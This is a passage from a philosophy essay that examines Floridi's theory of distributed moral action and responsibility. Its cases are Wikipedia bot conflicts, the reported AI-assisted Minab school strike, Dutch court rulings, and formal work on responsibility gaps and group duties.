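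These totals overstate the conflict between the bots. Bots edit far more than people do, and Tsvetkova and colleagues found that reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of humans' edits. Most of the apparent disagreement concerned links between language editions. Many editions began to get these links from a central database, Wikidata, in 2013, so Tsvetkova and colleagues thought the conflict had probably ended. In the interview *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor* (Yasseri, Floridi and Sutcliffe, 2017), Floridi still concluded from the study that without rules that promote collaboration, even good mechanisms may not lead to a good outcome.

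Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, doubted that most of the reverts were conflicts. Both had been Wikipedia volunteers for over ten years, and they looked up what the bots had been doing. In February 2009, for example, an editor put spaces around the dash in the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States. A bot called Xqbot then updated a redirect page to point to the new title. Seven months later another editor removed the spaces, and a second bot, DarknessBot, changed the redirect back. By the usual measure DarknessBot had reverted Xqbot, but both were running the same code to keep links working after people changed the title.

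Geiger and Halfaker counted 561,936 cases across seven languages in which one bot reverted another's edit to an article. In 93.9% of cases, the reverted bot never responded. They sorted the reverts by kind of work and looked for pairs of bots that had repeatedly reverted each other on the same page within a fairly short time. This left 3,007 reverts, about 0.5% of the total, that might be real conflicts. Because the sorting relied largely on the bots' own edit summaries, which can be wrong, they also checked samples of the edits.

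The few real fights between bots are the most useful cases for testing the definition. Mathbot maintained lists of mathematical topics and wrote its links in a long form that repeated the article's name. FrescoBot tidied up links of that form. Between April 2010 and October 2012, the two bots reverted each other 41 times before anyone noticed. Both tasks were legitimate, and the developers had no real disagreement. The conflict was a distributed action because neither bot could have kept it up alone. But it was hardly a moral one, since readers saw the same text whichever form the link took, which made the result about as neutral as the actions that led to it.

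A conflict between two bots in July 2016 did some harm, but of a different kind. CyberBot II was supposed to add archived copies of web pages to references whose links no longer worked. Because of a bug, it removed part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT repaired the damage, CyberBot II removed the text again, and the two reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages. The broken references were a small loss to readers, but they were caused by a bug in one bot, and the other bot was repairing them.

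In another case, an administrator set a bot called Cydebot to move articles about video games into a category with a longer name, but forgot to update the page where RussBot looked up which name to use. RussBot moved the articles back, and Cydebot moved them again. This is a very mild case of fault combined with interaction, because the conflict required both bots but began with a person's oversight.

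Wikipedia is a better example of distributed good. On the page where English Wikipedia's editors report vandalism, bots add some of the reports, administrators decide what to do, and other bots remove the reports that have been handled. Geiger and Halfaker found 54,946 reverts between bots on this page alone, nearly all of them part of this process. Keeping vandals out of an encyclopedia is good, but removing one old report contributes very little to it. Like the charity card, this case fits Floridi's definition only if we count such small contributions as neutral.

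Wikipedia's bots learn little, although Floridi describes them as able to learn from their environment. A bot that fixes redirects applies the same rule every time, and Mathbot and FrescoBot carried on for two and a half years without either changing its behaviour. There is more learning if we include the people, since the developer fixed the problem once someone raised it. In a deeper dispute over Mathbot's lists, Wikipedians argued for two months and 17,500 words before agreeing that the lists in the encyclopedia would follow the usual guidelines and that Mathbot would keep separate lists elsewhere.

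The community of people and bots is therefore adaptable, but almost entirely because of the people. Tsvetkova and colleagues attributed the bots' disagreements to the lack of a formal way for their owners to coordinate. Geiger and Halfaker point out that English Wikipedia has had a Bot Approvals Group in some form since 2004. The group must approve each task a bot performs, and any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions.

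### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. The conflict research group Airwars reports in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* that it has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media put the toll at 182, according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

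American forces were using the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* relays a description of the system by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and suggested how to carry out the attack.

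The members of this system include the analysts who kept the intelligence up to date or failed to, the databases, Maven, the lawyers and other reviewers, and the commanders who approved the strikes. Several of them seem to have had a chance to prevent the attack. Cohen's CNN report cites sources who say that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that the intelligence was severely out of date. Two of them say the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the platform for preparing targets and repeatedly called for the old intelligence to be re-verified. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes another missed warning, a note that identified one of the targets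 as a school.

Accounts of the AI's role differ. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military leaders say that a known military compound like the one in Minab would have been a "deliberate" target. It would probably have come from a list the US had compiled over decades, and people would have reviewed it again in the last day or two before the strike. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*, relaying New York Times reporting, also points to old data and treats an AI error as an unlikely cause.

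Later reports give AI a larger role. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), from a partisan newsletter, relays a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials listed overreliance on AI as a cause, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts. These accounts are compatible. The mistake could have come from an old list, Maven could have passed it on, and people in a hurry could have trusted the recommendation.

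Retired general David Petraeus said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes. A human could have made the final decision even if people relied too much on the software.

Official findings are scarce. The New York Times reported that an American military investigation had preliminarily concluded by 11 March that the US was responsible. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. According to Cohen, the investigators submitted their report to US Central Command in April. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites an October Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would withhold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. EconoTimes still described the inquiry as unpublished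 on 23 October. It also reported a United Nations mission's conclusion that there are grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

If the reports about the warnings are right, the strike fails the test of neutrality. The record determined where a missile would land, so ignoring a reminder to update it was not trivial in the way it would be for a library catalogue. Even if only one outdated record in 500 hid a building with 100 civilians inside, skipping a single check would lead to an average of 0.2 deaths. Approving the strike was not neutral either, since anyone who orders a missile attack makes a decision about killing people.

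Some contributions may have been neutral. An analyst who described the site accurately many years ago did nothing wrong if the site changed later, and neither did the operator of a satellite that photographed it. But a US official told Cohen that the failures went back years and involved multiple layers of possible missteps. The strike isn't a distributed moral action just because some contributions were neutral. Floridi says that when a harm reduces to individual wrongs, it may be hard in practice to work out who is responsible for what, but this poses no special conceptual problem.

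The strike did depend on interaction, because neither the outdated record nor the failure to check it would have caused harm alone. Minab therefore shows that a harm can require several contributions even when each is an ordinary wrong.

This classification depends on anonymous sources and could change. If the Pentagon's report showed that the commanders never saw the alerts because the software buried them among thousands of others, their approval would look less reckless, and the case would be somewhat closer to a distributed moral action. We would still have to ask who chose to approve targets too quickly to check them.

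The targeting system as a whole could well be an agent. It takes in information and acts on its surroundings, it selects targets through its own processes, and armies revise their procedures. Its ability to learn from this strike is more doubtful. Cohen's sources say that Central Command "locked down" interviews with service members involved in the strike, although the information could have helped commanders still attacking Iran avoid similar mistakes. Even if the system is adaptable enough to be an agent, the strike is not a distributed moral action, because too many of the contributions were already wrong.

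### Distributed action and shared fault

| Case | Were the members' actions neutral? | Did interaction produce the result? | Is the whole an agent? | What kind of case is it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing programs | Yes, unless someone knew or should have known the likely effect | Yes | Yes, if we record only joint results while the programs learn | Distributed evil, if overcharging is bad enough |
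| Mathbot and FrescoBot | Yes | Yes | Only if we include the people who run them | Distributed, but too trivial to be good or evil |
| Clearing vandalism reports | Only if very small goods count as neutral | Yes, people and bots each do part of the work | Only if we include the people | Possibly distributed good |
| The Minab strike | No, according to the reports so far | Yes | Probably | Shared fault |

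A better test for telling a distributed evil from ordinary shared fault is whether the harm would still have happened if every member had taken reasonable care, given what that member or the people in charge of it could have known. If reasonable care would have prevented the harm, at least some members were at fault. Neither the number of members nor the presence of AI separates the two cases.

Mathbot and FrescoBot would have reverted each other even if both developers had written perfect code for their own tasks. Two careful bakers who had never heard of algorithmic collusion could install pricing programs and end up overcharging the town. At Minab, by contrast, reasonably careful people would have answered the alerts, and a proper check would probably have revealed the school.

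As with the two drugs, the answer can change once people know of the danger. Bakers who have read about pricing programs may be partly to blame for the high prices. The test also allows for mixed cases, in which some harm would have occurred anyway but carelessness made it worse.

The distinction affects what needs to change. The American military already had a safeguard against outdated intelligence, but commanders reportedly bypassed it. Calling the strike a distributed moral action would draw attention away from that decision. The bakers have broken no agreement and ignored no warning, so following the existing rules more carefully would not lower the price of bread, and someone would have to change the rules or the software.

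## Whether the system or its members answer for the outcome

Two careful bakers who install pricing programs have broken no rule, but their customers pay £2 for a loaf that might have cost £1.10. In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi proposes that everyone who helped cause such an outcome is fully responsible for it by default, whatever they intended. Other philosophers look for an organised group that can answer for the outcome collectively, and accept that sometimes no such group exists and nobody is responsible.

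### Responsibility without intention

Floridi thinks moral philosophers have neglected these cases because they tie responsibility to intention, and people do not intend everything their intended actions cause. If Alice means to open a window and the draught blows out a candle, she need not have meant to blow out the candle. The same is true of two people. When Alice put down the bag and Bob switched off the light, neither of them, alone or together, meant a colleague to trip.

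Ethics will neglect distributed outcomes if its purpose is to reward and punish individuals. Rewards and punishments can guide people's choices only if they depend on what people meant to do, since otherwise they might as well be random. Nobody meant the distributed outcome, so it would be unfair to reward or punish anyone for it. Floridi rejects that view of ethics' purpose. If ethics also judges actions by their effect on the receiver, we need to know whose behaviour to change, whether or not they meant any harm.

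In his 2016 paper, Floridi uses "responsible" more broadly than he and Sanders did in 2004, when they reserved it for agents with the right intentions. He now counts agents as responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and can learn from it and change what they do. Some software meets this condition, so a pricing program and the baker who installed it could both be responsible for the price of bread.

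### The network and the five steps

Floridi models a multi-agent system as an artificial neural network. Past circumstances are the input, the agents are the connected units in the middle, and the distributed moral action is the output. If the output is bad, he assigns responsibility back to all the agents, much as "back propagation" sends an error backwards through a neural network during training. A society corrects its agents through laws, codes of conduct, incentives and social pressure.

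The procedure has five steps:

1. Identify the distributed moral action.
2. Identify the network of agents that caused it.
3. Treat every agent in the network as equally and fully responsible, at least to begin with.
4. Correct the outcome.
5. Repeat until the outcome is good enough.

In the bakery case, the outcome is bread at £2. The network includes the bakers, their programs and the firm that sells the software. The bakers might cap their prices, the firm might retrain its product, and somebody would check the price again a month later.

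The second step is harder than it looks because the customers' purchases taught the programs what people would pay. If causing the outcome is enough, the customers share full responsibility for overcharging themselves. Floridi leaves the analysis of causation to later work. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, mentions a legal test that would help, under which an action counts as a contribution if it is a necessary element of some set of actions that is sufficient for the result. If all 50 villagers take an extra fish and 31 would have been enough to make the fish population crash, each villager belongs to some set of exactly 31, so each has contributed. Under this test, the bakeries' customers still count as contributors, because nobody can be overcharged without buying.

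Real back propagation is also more discriminating than the third step. Suppose a network multiplies the inputs 3 and 1 by a weight of 1 each and adds the results, giving 4 when the right answer is 2. The first weight affects the output three times as much as the second, so back propagation corrects it three times as much, whereas Floridi's rule would treat both weights alike. Lowering the weights by 0.6 and 0.2 brings the output to 0.4 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

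His third step draws more on *strict liability*, the legal rule that people can be liable for damage they caused even if they were careful and meant no harm. It often applies to people who keep animals or make defective products. Floridi takes inspiration from the rule but does not adopt its legal details. Strict liability helped make corporations liable as legal persons, whereas he wants responsibility to stay with the individual agents.

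The fifth step may be unnecessary if the agents know the rule in advance. Floridi wants the rule to be *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose a landlord writes to each of four tenants privately, saying that all four will answer for any noise after midnight. Each tenant knows the rule but may think the others don't. If he announces it to all four together, each can also expect the others to keep quiet, and can complain if they don't.

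Holding everyone answerable prevents harm only if people can foresee it. If a doctor and a dentist prescribe drugs that interact in a way nobody has seen before, knowing that both will answer for the interaction cannot help them avoid it. At most, it will make them check more carefully in general. The proposal therefore prevents the least harm in the cases that best fit the definition of a distributed moral action.

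Agents bear full responsibility by default, but those who can show that they took no part in the interactions that led to the outcome bear less, or none.

### Three cyclists and four boats

Floridi illustrates the proposal with two decisions of the Dutch Supreme Court. Dutch traffic rules allow two cyclists to ride side by side if they do not endanger anyone. In a 1948 case, a third cyclist had joined two others. According to Floridi, the court held each of the three entirely responsible, not just the newcomer, because any of them could easily have put things right by braking for a moment.

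In the other case, from 1931, a fourth boat had tied up next to three others on the river Merwede, where at most three could lawfully moor side by side outside the harbours. This time the court held only the fourth responsible, because the others would have found it much harder to correct the situation. A boat on the inside can hardly leave until its neighbours make room.

In both cases, the arrangement was lawful until one more member joined, and would have become lawful again if any one member had left. The cases differed in how much a member stood to lose by leaving. Floridi concludes that sending responsibility back through a network takes judgement, but that courts already do it.

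The rulings support responsibility without fault less than Floridi suggests. A cyclist who could end a hazard by braking but doesn't has done something wrong, however small, and so has a skipper who ties up a fourth boat where the limit is three. If everyone had taken reasonable care, neither situation would have lasted. In the cyclists' case, the court also relied on what each cyclist could have done, whereas faultless responsibility is supposed to apply even to people who could have done nothing.

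The boat case also widens the exception to the default. Floridi introduces the exception for agents who were not involved, but the first three boats were involved, since four boats cannot be abreast without them. The court excused them because of the burden of moving. Floridi later accepts this broader reason for excusing agents and suggests that responsibility could be proportional to an agent's ability to avoid the outcome. His example is two cyclists who are chained together and riding to a locksmith when a third joins them.

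### Unfairness and excessive caution

Floridi gives two replies to the objection that it seems unfair to hold people responsible for something they neither intended nor could have prevented. First, some evil is tragic, and people do find themselves responsible for things they could not have avoided. He cites the legal philosopher Tony Honoré, who held that we can be responsible for outcomes simply because we intervened in the world, even when we were unlucky. Second, announcing the rule publicly makes up for part of the unfairness, because people know the rule before they act and its aim is to prevent harm, not to punish.

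The first reply is hard to reconcile with the example of the chained cyclists. If they are excused because they could not avoid the outcome, people in tragic cases should be excused too. The second reply helps only people who can act on the warning. Floridi concedes in a footnote that a successful executive can oppose an immoral policy or resign, while a young employee may not be able to.

Floridi defends the scheme as realistic because we already blame chief executives, generals and prime ministers for mistakes they knew nothing about. He adds that spreading responsibility across the whole network would be less crude. But we blame leaders partly because they can give orders and choose their staff, and a junior clerk can do neither.

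Another worry is that people will become too cautious. Suppose ten neighbours share a wood-fired oven worth £150 a year to each of them, and its smoke does £1,000 of damage to the street. If each neighbour answers for a tenth of the damage, they can compensate the street in full and still be £50 better off each. If each has to answer for the whole £1,000, nobody will light the oven. Floridi notes that nobody would use a common resource if using it once made them fully responsible for its ruin. He suggests incentives to take reasonable risks, modelled on insurance. But insurance would make the oven worth using only if the insurers paid £1,000 in total, rather than £1,000 for each neighbour, and then each neighbour would in effect be answering for a tenth of the damage.

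Some people may also be more cautious than others. A prudent cyclist may stop riding in pairs, while a reckless one keeps joining other people and leaves it to them to drop back. Floridi answers that reckless people remain individually responsible for taking excessive risks, that incentives can narrow this difference, and that the other two cyclists can complain to the third about the fine.

### Who acts and who answers

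In *Distributed Morality*, Floridi treats Alice and Bob together as a "supra-agent" that causes actions of its own. The paper ends by calling for powerful multi-agent systems to deal with global moral problems, because "Big issues call for big agents." In 2016, however, he insisted that faultless responsibility belongs to the agents in the network, not to the network itself.

These positions are compatible. The supra-agent appears only at a level of abstraction that leaves out Alice and Bob, while assigning responsibility to the members requires a level that includes them. The network can therefore be the source of the evil while its members are responsible for it. But then the members answer for the evil even though nothing they did was evil in itself, and the supra-agent that did it never answers. If the supra-agent really acts, we need to know why it cannot answer for its actions. The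 simplest explanation is that many networks have no means of doing so.

### Groups that can answer for themselves

The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank in the English Channel in 1987, and almost 200 people died. An inquiry found very bad safety standards throughout the company that ran it, but nobody faced legal responsibility on a scale that matched the disaster. This is a much-discussed example of a *responsibility gap*, where too little responsibility for a harm falls on anyone. List thinks holding the company itself responsible could have closed the gap.

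He does not infer this merely from gaps being undesirable. He also imagines a freak accident in which pedestrians stampede although neither they, the police nor the local government did anything wrong. He thinks nobody is responsible in that case, including the crowd as a whole, because a group can be responsible only if it is the right sort of thing and this crowd is too shapeless.

List and Philip Pettit call such organised groups *group agents*. In List's account, an agent represents how things are, has goals, and acts on both. Even a thermostat meets this definition. To be fit to be held responsible, an agent must also be able to judge its choices morally and act on those judgements, have access to the information it needs, and have control over what it chooses. List sees no reason why a company with suitable procedures could not meet these conditions.

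He uses a puzzle called the *discursive dilemma* to show that a group's view can differ from its members' views. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable only if he did the action, the contract prohibited it and the contract was valid.

| Question | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did he do it? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
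| Did the contract prohibit it? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Was the contract valid? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is he liable? | No | No | No | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers are not, because yes answers to the first three questions imply that the defendant is liable. If the court votes only on those questions and derives the verdict from them, it finds the defendant liable although every judge believes he is not. List concludes that we cannot always divide a group's responsibility among its members, since none of these judges supported the verdict.

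We can trace more of the responsibility to individual judges than this suggests. Suppose the contract was invalid, so the verdict was wrong. Judges 2 and 3 both voted that it was valid, and if either had voted the other way, the court would have reached the right verdict. Both knew that the votes on the three questions would settle the case, so we can trace the wrong verdict to them, even if their mistake was honest.

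Braham and van Hees coined the term "responsibility void" for such gaps in 2011. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), they had already called it too quick to conclude that individual responsibility must fall short in principle. Their *Voids or Fragmentation* (2017) shows that, in a large class of cases, a procedure without a dictator can rule out voids only if it allows different people to be responsible for different features of the outcome. In the court example, judges 2 and 3 answer for the finding that the contract was valid, and nobody answers for the verdict as a whole.

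In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) extends the account to machines. He regards group agents as a special case of AI whose hardware is people and rules instead of electronics. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it is fit to be held responsible or if legal representatives take full responsibility for it. Where neither is realistic, he suggests strict liability for owners or operators. Floridi's scheme would instead spread responsibility over the whole network.

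A reply, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, objects that requiring AI to be moral is too demanding, since its quality can be checked in other ways. It adds that transferring liability plausibly fills a gap only if there is already independent reason to hold the group responsible. This is a fair point about the bakeries, because a contract could make the software firm pay for overcharging without showing that the firm had done anything to deserve it.

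### Which groups can have duties

Having a duty to act is different from answering for past harm. In *Precis of Group Duties*, a summary of a 2019 book, Collins divides groups into three types. A *collective*, such as a university, has a group-level decision procedure that can take moral considerations into account. A *coalition*, such as liberals, has no such procedure, but its members share a goal, know that the others share it and are disposed to work together. Any other set of agents, such as humankind, is a *combination*.

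Collins argues that collectives are the only groups that can have duties, because a duty requires the ability to make decisions. Collins starts from the claim that whoever fulfils a duty acquires moral worth. Moral worth requires acting for psychological reasons that match what makes the action right, and anything that acts for such reasons has made a decision. Having a duty requires being able to fulfil it, so anything that has a duty must be able to decide.

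The starting claim is doubtful, because a shopkeeper who gives correct change only to keep her customers has done her duty, even though on Kant's view her action has no moral worth. The argument needs only the weaker claim that anything with a duty must be *able* to fulfil it for the right reasons. The shopkeeper meets this condition, since she could have been honest for honesty's sake, but the river traffic on the Merwede does not.

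The three cyclists fail this test too. They are a combination if they are strangers who happen to draw level, and a coalition if they are friends who all know they are riding to the same beach. Either way, they have no means of deciding anything as a group. They also fail List's conditions, since they have no group judgement about whether riding three abreast is wrong. They might count as a collective only if they had agreed, for example, that the rider on the left would call out when to go into single file. Collins allows collectives to be informal, to last only a few minutes and even to have a dictator. The 1948 ruling did not depend on any of this, because the court held each cyclist responsible and did not need to treat the group as a fourth party.

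People say that humankind has a duty to stop using fossil fuels. Collins takes such statements to imply that individuals have duties to act in response to one another, aiming at the outcome. Sometimes this means forming a collective that can act. Collins also holds that whenever a collective has a duty, at least one member has a duty too. Tamminga and Hindriks (2019), in *The irreducibility of collective obligations*, use a formal logic of action to distinguish what people ought to do as individuals from what they ought to do as members of a group. They argue that a group's obligation need not reduce to its members' obligations as individuals.

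### Gaps and diffusion

Some recent work examines when responsibility gaps must occur. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) count an agent as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. In one of their examples, the president must authorise the launch of American Minuteman II missiles, and then two officers 12 feet apart must turn their keys at the same moment. If the missiles are launched, all three are responsible, because each could have prevented it. If the president gives the order and an officer does not turn the key, nobody is responsible for the failure to launch, because nobody could have guaranteed a launch.

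This result is strange, since we would normally hold the officer who refused responsible for doing so. The definition requires the power to settle the outcome alone, which is a demanding condition for anyone in a network.

Naumov and Tao prove that when the agents know everything that has happened so far, a procedure has no gaps if and only if it is an *elected dictatorship*, meaning that every path to a decision includes a point where one agent can settle the matter either way. The opposite problem is *diffusion*, in which several agents are responsible at once and can blame one another. For procedures in which agents take turns, Naumov and Tao show in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) that only elected dictatorships avoid diffusion. If there are only two agents, avoiding it requires one of them to be a dictator from the start.

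The order in which people act can affect who is responsible for the outcome. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, imagine a dance team of one woman, Ann, and two men, Bob and Charles. Each dancer has a red, a white and a blue costume, and at the opening of a competition a man and a woman from each team must wear the same colour. Suppose the three arrive in different colours. If they chose without knowing one another's choices, nobody is responsible, because nobody could have guaranteed a match. This is a responsibility gap. If Ann chose first, then Bob, then Charles, both men are responsible, because each could have matched her. This is diffusion. If Ann chose last, she alone could have ensured a match, so there is neither a gap nor diffusion. Changing the order does not always help. Jiang and Naumov prove that there is no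 efficient general method for checking a procedure for gaps or diffusion, even when everyone acts once in a fixed order.

By this standard, the three cyclists are a case of diffusion, as the court in effect found. The boats are a harder case because the definition ignores how difficult it would have been to act otherwise. If the first three could have left with great effort, they are as responsible as the fourth. Both bakers are also responsible, since either could have kept bread at £1.10 whatever the other charged.

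Either the doctor or the dentist could have saved the patient by prescribing something else, so on the simple definition both are responsible for her death. But Naumov and Tao also discuss a man who draws a straw without knowing which is long, and they agree that he should not answer for his choice. To be responsible, an agent must also know which strategy would prevent the outcome. With this condition added, nobody is responsible for the patient's death.

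Faultless responsibility closes every such gap by making everyone responsible, which spreads responsibility as widely as possible. Floridi is aware of the danger that "everybody's problem becomes nobody's responsibility". He therefore makes each agent fully responsible instead of dividing responsibility among them, so that blaming someone else does not reduce one's own part. This is a good answer as long as agents cannot escape this default by showing that they were less involved or less able to help. Once they can, each has a reason to blame others again.

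Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the responsibility gaps people attribute to AI are versions of older problems. Depending on the kind of agency we attribute to AI, a gap reduces either to the *problem of many hands*, where so many people contributed that it is hard to say who should answer for what, or to the question of whether collectives can be responsible. On the reports so far, the Minab strike is clearly a problem of many hands. The two bakeries fit less well, because we know what each baker did and, as rivals, they have no organisation that could answer for the price. Anyone who rejects Floridi's default would have to treat the overcharging as List treats the stampede, as something bad for which nobody is responsible until someone learns of it and lets it continue.

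### Three candidates for the agent's place

A duty such as "keep your own promises" must belong to an agent. In the case of the crowded lane, the candidates are the people who use it, the company behind the navigation app, and the traffic network as a whole.

The safest choice is to hold the individual members responsible. A driver can make a promise, remember it and explain why she broke it. Floridi also proposed in 2016 that responsibility lies with the members. He counts learning software among them, while Collins's test would admit the app only if it can make decisions for moral reasons. If it can't, the driver and her app have no decision procedure apart from the driver's own judgement, and the pair's duties are just the driver's duties. But in a genuine distributed moral action no member has done anything wrong, and one driver who avoids the lane will hardly make it quieter, so it may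 be unclear what any one member should do differently.

An organised group can often do more. The company can promise residents that it will keep through traffic out, notice that it has broken that promise, and change the routes it suggests to everyone. It may also have its own intentions, which some constraints seem to require. Wikipedia's editors and their Bot Approvals Group are similarly organised, as is a military command. But the company answers only for what it controls, which does not include the traffic lights, rival apps or people who already know the shortcut.

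The loose network includes all of these, and at a suitable level of abstraction it may meet Floridi and Sanders's criteria for agency. But it cannot make a promise or consider whether it has kept one. If such a network is responsible for anything, the responsibility falls directly on its members. List quotes the philosopher Virginia Held, who argued in 1970 that if a random collection of people is morally responsible for something, then each of them is. She argued that this does not follow for an organised group, because the group also includes its method of making decisions. Floridi's rule therefore suits crowds and traffic better than companies.

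If the drivers, the company and the council set up a committee with power over the lane, their loose network would become an organised group that could make promises to the residents. On Collins's view, they may each have a duty to help set up such a committee.

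## Whether the theory can judge anything but outcomes

A committee with power over the crowded lane could promise the residents to keep through traffic out. It is less clear that Floridi's theory lets anyone judge a network by whether it keeps its own promises, and not just by how much traffic the residents have to put up with. The case against runs as follows:

1. We can judge a mindless system only from the receiver's side, by how it affects those it reaches.
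2. That kind of judgement ranks states of the world without regard to who produced them.
3. Agent-relative principles, such as "keep your own promises", need such regard.

If all three premises are true, mindless distributed agents are subject only to agent-neutral standards. Floridi does not give this argument, though its first two premises draw on things he says. The third comes from the definition of an agent-relative reason. Something must be wrong with the argument, because one of the standards he and Sanders propose for software is agent-relative.

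### The turn to the receiver

The first premise comes from *Distributed Morality*, where Floridi focuses on the receiver of an action rather than its sender because some networks may be mindless.

This skips a possibility that Floridi himself describes four years later in *Faultless responsibility*, which distinguishes three approaches to ethics. Virtue ethics looks at the agent's character and plans, deontology and consequentialism can look at the action, and environmental ethics can set both aside and look at whatever the action affects. If a network has no motives, we can't judge it by them, but we can still judge the kind of action it performs. Suppose a hospital's mail system sends a patient's record to a stranger, who deletes it unread. The patient is no worse off and the system had no motive, but it still disclosed a confidential record. Disclosure doesn't require an intention, though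 some other kinds of action, such as lying, do seem to involve one.

Floridi chose to judge only from the receiver's side when he turned to networks. The theory of mindless morality did not require this choice either, since Floridi and Sanders said in 2004 that their criterion for a moral agent was neither consequentialist nor intentionalist.

Floridi did not mean the theory to replace every other kind of judgement. In 2016, he called an ethics without intentions a "necessary complement" to the ethics of intentional actions. His method of assigning responsibility also leaves open which states are good, and could even move a system from a good state to a bad one. Someone using it could therefore count a company's broken promise as a bad state.

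The premise also has a false implication. Floridi wants a level of abstraction so uniform that we can treat even individual people as mindless. If describing agents as mindless left only agent-neutral standards for them, Ana's promise to help her neighbour move house would stop binding her as soon as somebody described her this way. It plainly still binds her, even though the description leaves it out.

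A supporter of the argument could reply that Ana has a mind at some other level of abstraction, while a network may have none at any level. This is fair, but it changes the question to whether agent-relative standards require a mind, and shifting attention to the receiver does nothing to show that they do.

### Causing destruction and failing to prevent it

"Without regard to who produced them", in the second premise, could mean that the ranking doesn't depend on who did what, or that it is the same for everyone. Suppose people think a killing by a police officer is worse than a killing by a burglar. Their ranking depends on who did the killing, but officers and burglars could all accept it, and it would give all of them the same reason to prevent killings by the police. Under a constraint against killing, by contrast, each officer must treat his own killings differently from his colleagues'.

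Hammerton, in *Relativized Rankings*, draws this distinction between position-neutral rankings of outcomes and position-relative ones, which depend on the evaluator's own place in the situation. The argument works only if receiver-side judgement produces a position-neutral ranking. Recording the agents' names would not be enough to make the ranking agent-relative.

The best place to test this is the theory of value behind Floridi's work on networks. Floridi, in *Information Ethics, its Nature and Scope*, holds that everything that exists, from people to books and stones, has at least a minimal claim to respect. He calls the whole of it the *infosphere*. He uses *entropy* for the destruction or corruption of anything in it, which is not what physicists mean by the word. He then states four laws, numbered from zero:

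- 0\. Entropy ought not to be caused (the "null law").
- 1\. Entropy ought to be prevented.
- 2\. Entropy ought to be removed.
- 3\. The flourishing of the infosphere and of the things in it ought to be promoted.

The passive wording leaves out who must follow each law, although Floridi says the laws would be easy to rewrite as dos and don'ts for agents.

Floridi grades failures by the number of the law they break. The lower the number, the worse the process and the more blameworthy its source. Causing destruction, which breaks the null law, is therefore worse than failing to prevent it, which breaks the next one. If only the amount of destruction mattered, the null law would add nothing to the next, because a record that a program deleted would count the same as one it failed to save. So we cannot apply the grading without knowing what each agent caused.

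Suppose three programs are each about to delete a record from an archive. A fourth program can stop them only by deleting an equally valuable record itself, because that deletion locks the disk. Deleting the record would break the null law, while doing nothing would break only the law about prevention. Doing nothing is therefore the lesser failure, even though the archive loses three records instead of one. Read this way, the null law works like a constraint.

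It could also be read as saying that deletions by programs are especially bad whoever commits them, so everyone should try to minimize them. The fourth program should then delete its record, since one deletion is better than three. This position-neutral reading fits the passive wording but fits the grading less well, because Floridi grades each process by the law that the process itself breaks, and the program that holds back has deleted nothing.

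Other passages support the position-neutral reading. Floridi measures every agent's duty by its contribution to the flourishing of the infosphere. He admits that most actions we call good cause some entropy, and that we approve of them because they leave the infosphere better off on the whole. He compares this to a utilitarian weighing benefits against damage. By that measure, the fourth program does well to delete its record. Yet he also says that what makes a process commendable is satisfying the null law and at least one other law, "not the sum of the resulting effects".

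So the four laws contain both kinds of standard, and Floridi does not say how to weigh one against the other. We can't tell from the grading whether the program may delete one record to save three, or to save three million. That is a gap in the theory, but it also means the second premise doesn't describe the theory accurately.

### One filter and three others

The threshold function is a clearer counterexample. Under it, a mail filter counts as good if its error rate stays within an agreed tolerance.

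Suppose a firm has four filters, A, B, C and D, one for each department. Each handles 1,000 messages a week, normally misfiles 10 of them, and has a tolerance of 2%. On Monday, a new sender writes to A's department 20 times, and the department wants these messages. On Tuesday, the same sender will send each of the other departments 20 advertisements, which their filters will not recognise as advertising. But the filters share a list of banned senders, and any sender who has had 20 messages blocked is added to it. So if A wrongly blocks all 20 of Monday's messages, the sender will be banned and the other three filters will correctly block the advertisements.

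| What A does on Monday | A's error rate | Error rate of B, C and D | Error rate over all 4,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the messages through | 1% | 3% each | 2.5% |
| Blocks the messages | 3% | 1% each | 1.5% |

Having A block the messages would minimise both the number of errors and the number of filters over the limit. But under A's own threshold function, A is good if it lets them through and evil if it blocks them.

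Nagel's method shows why. Written out as a principle, the standard is:

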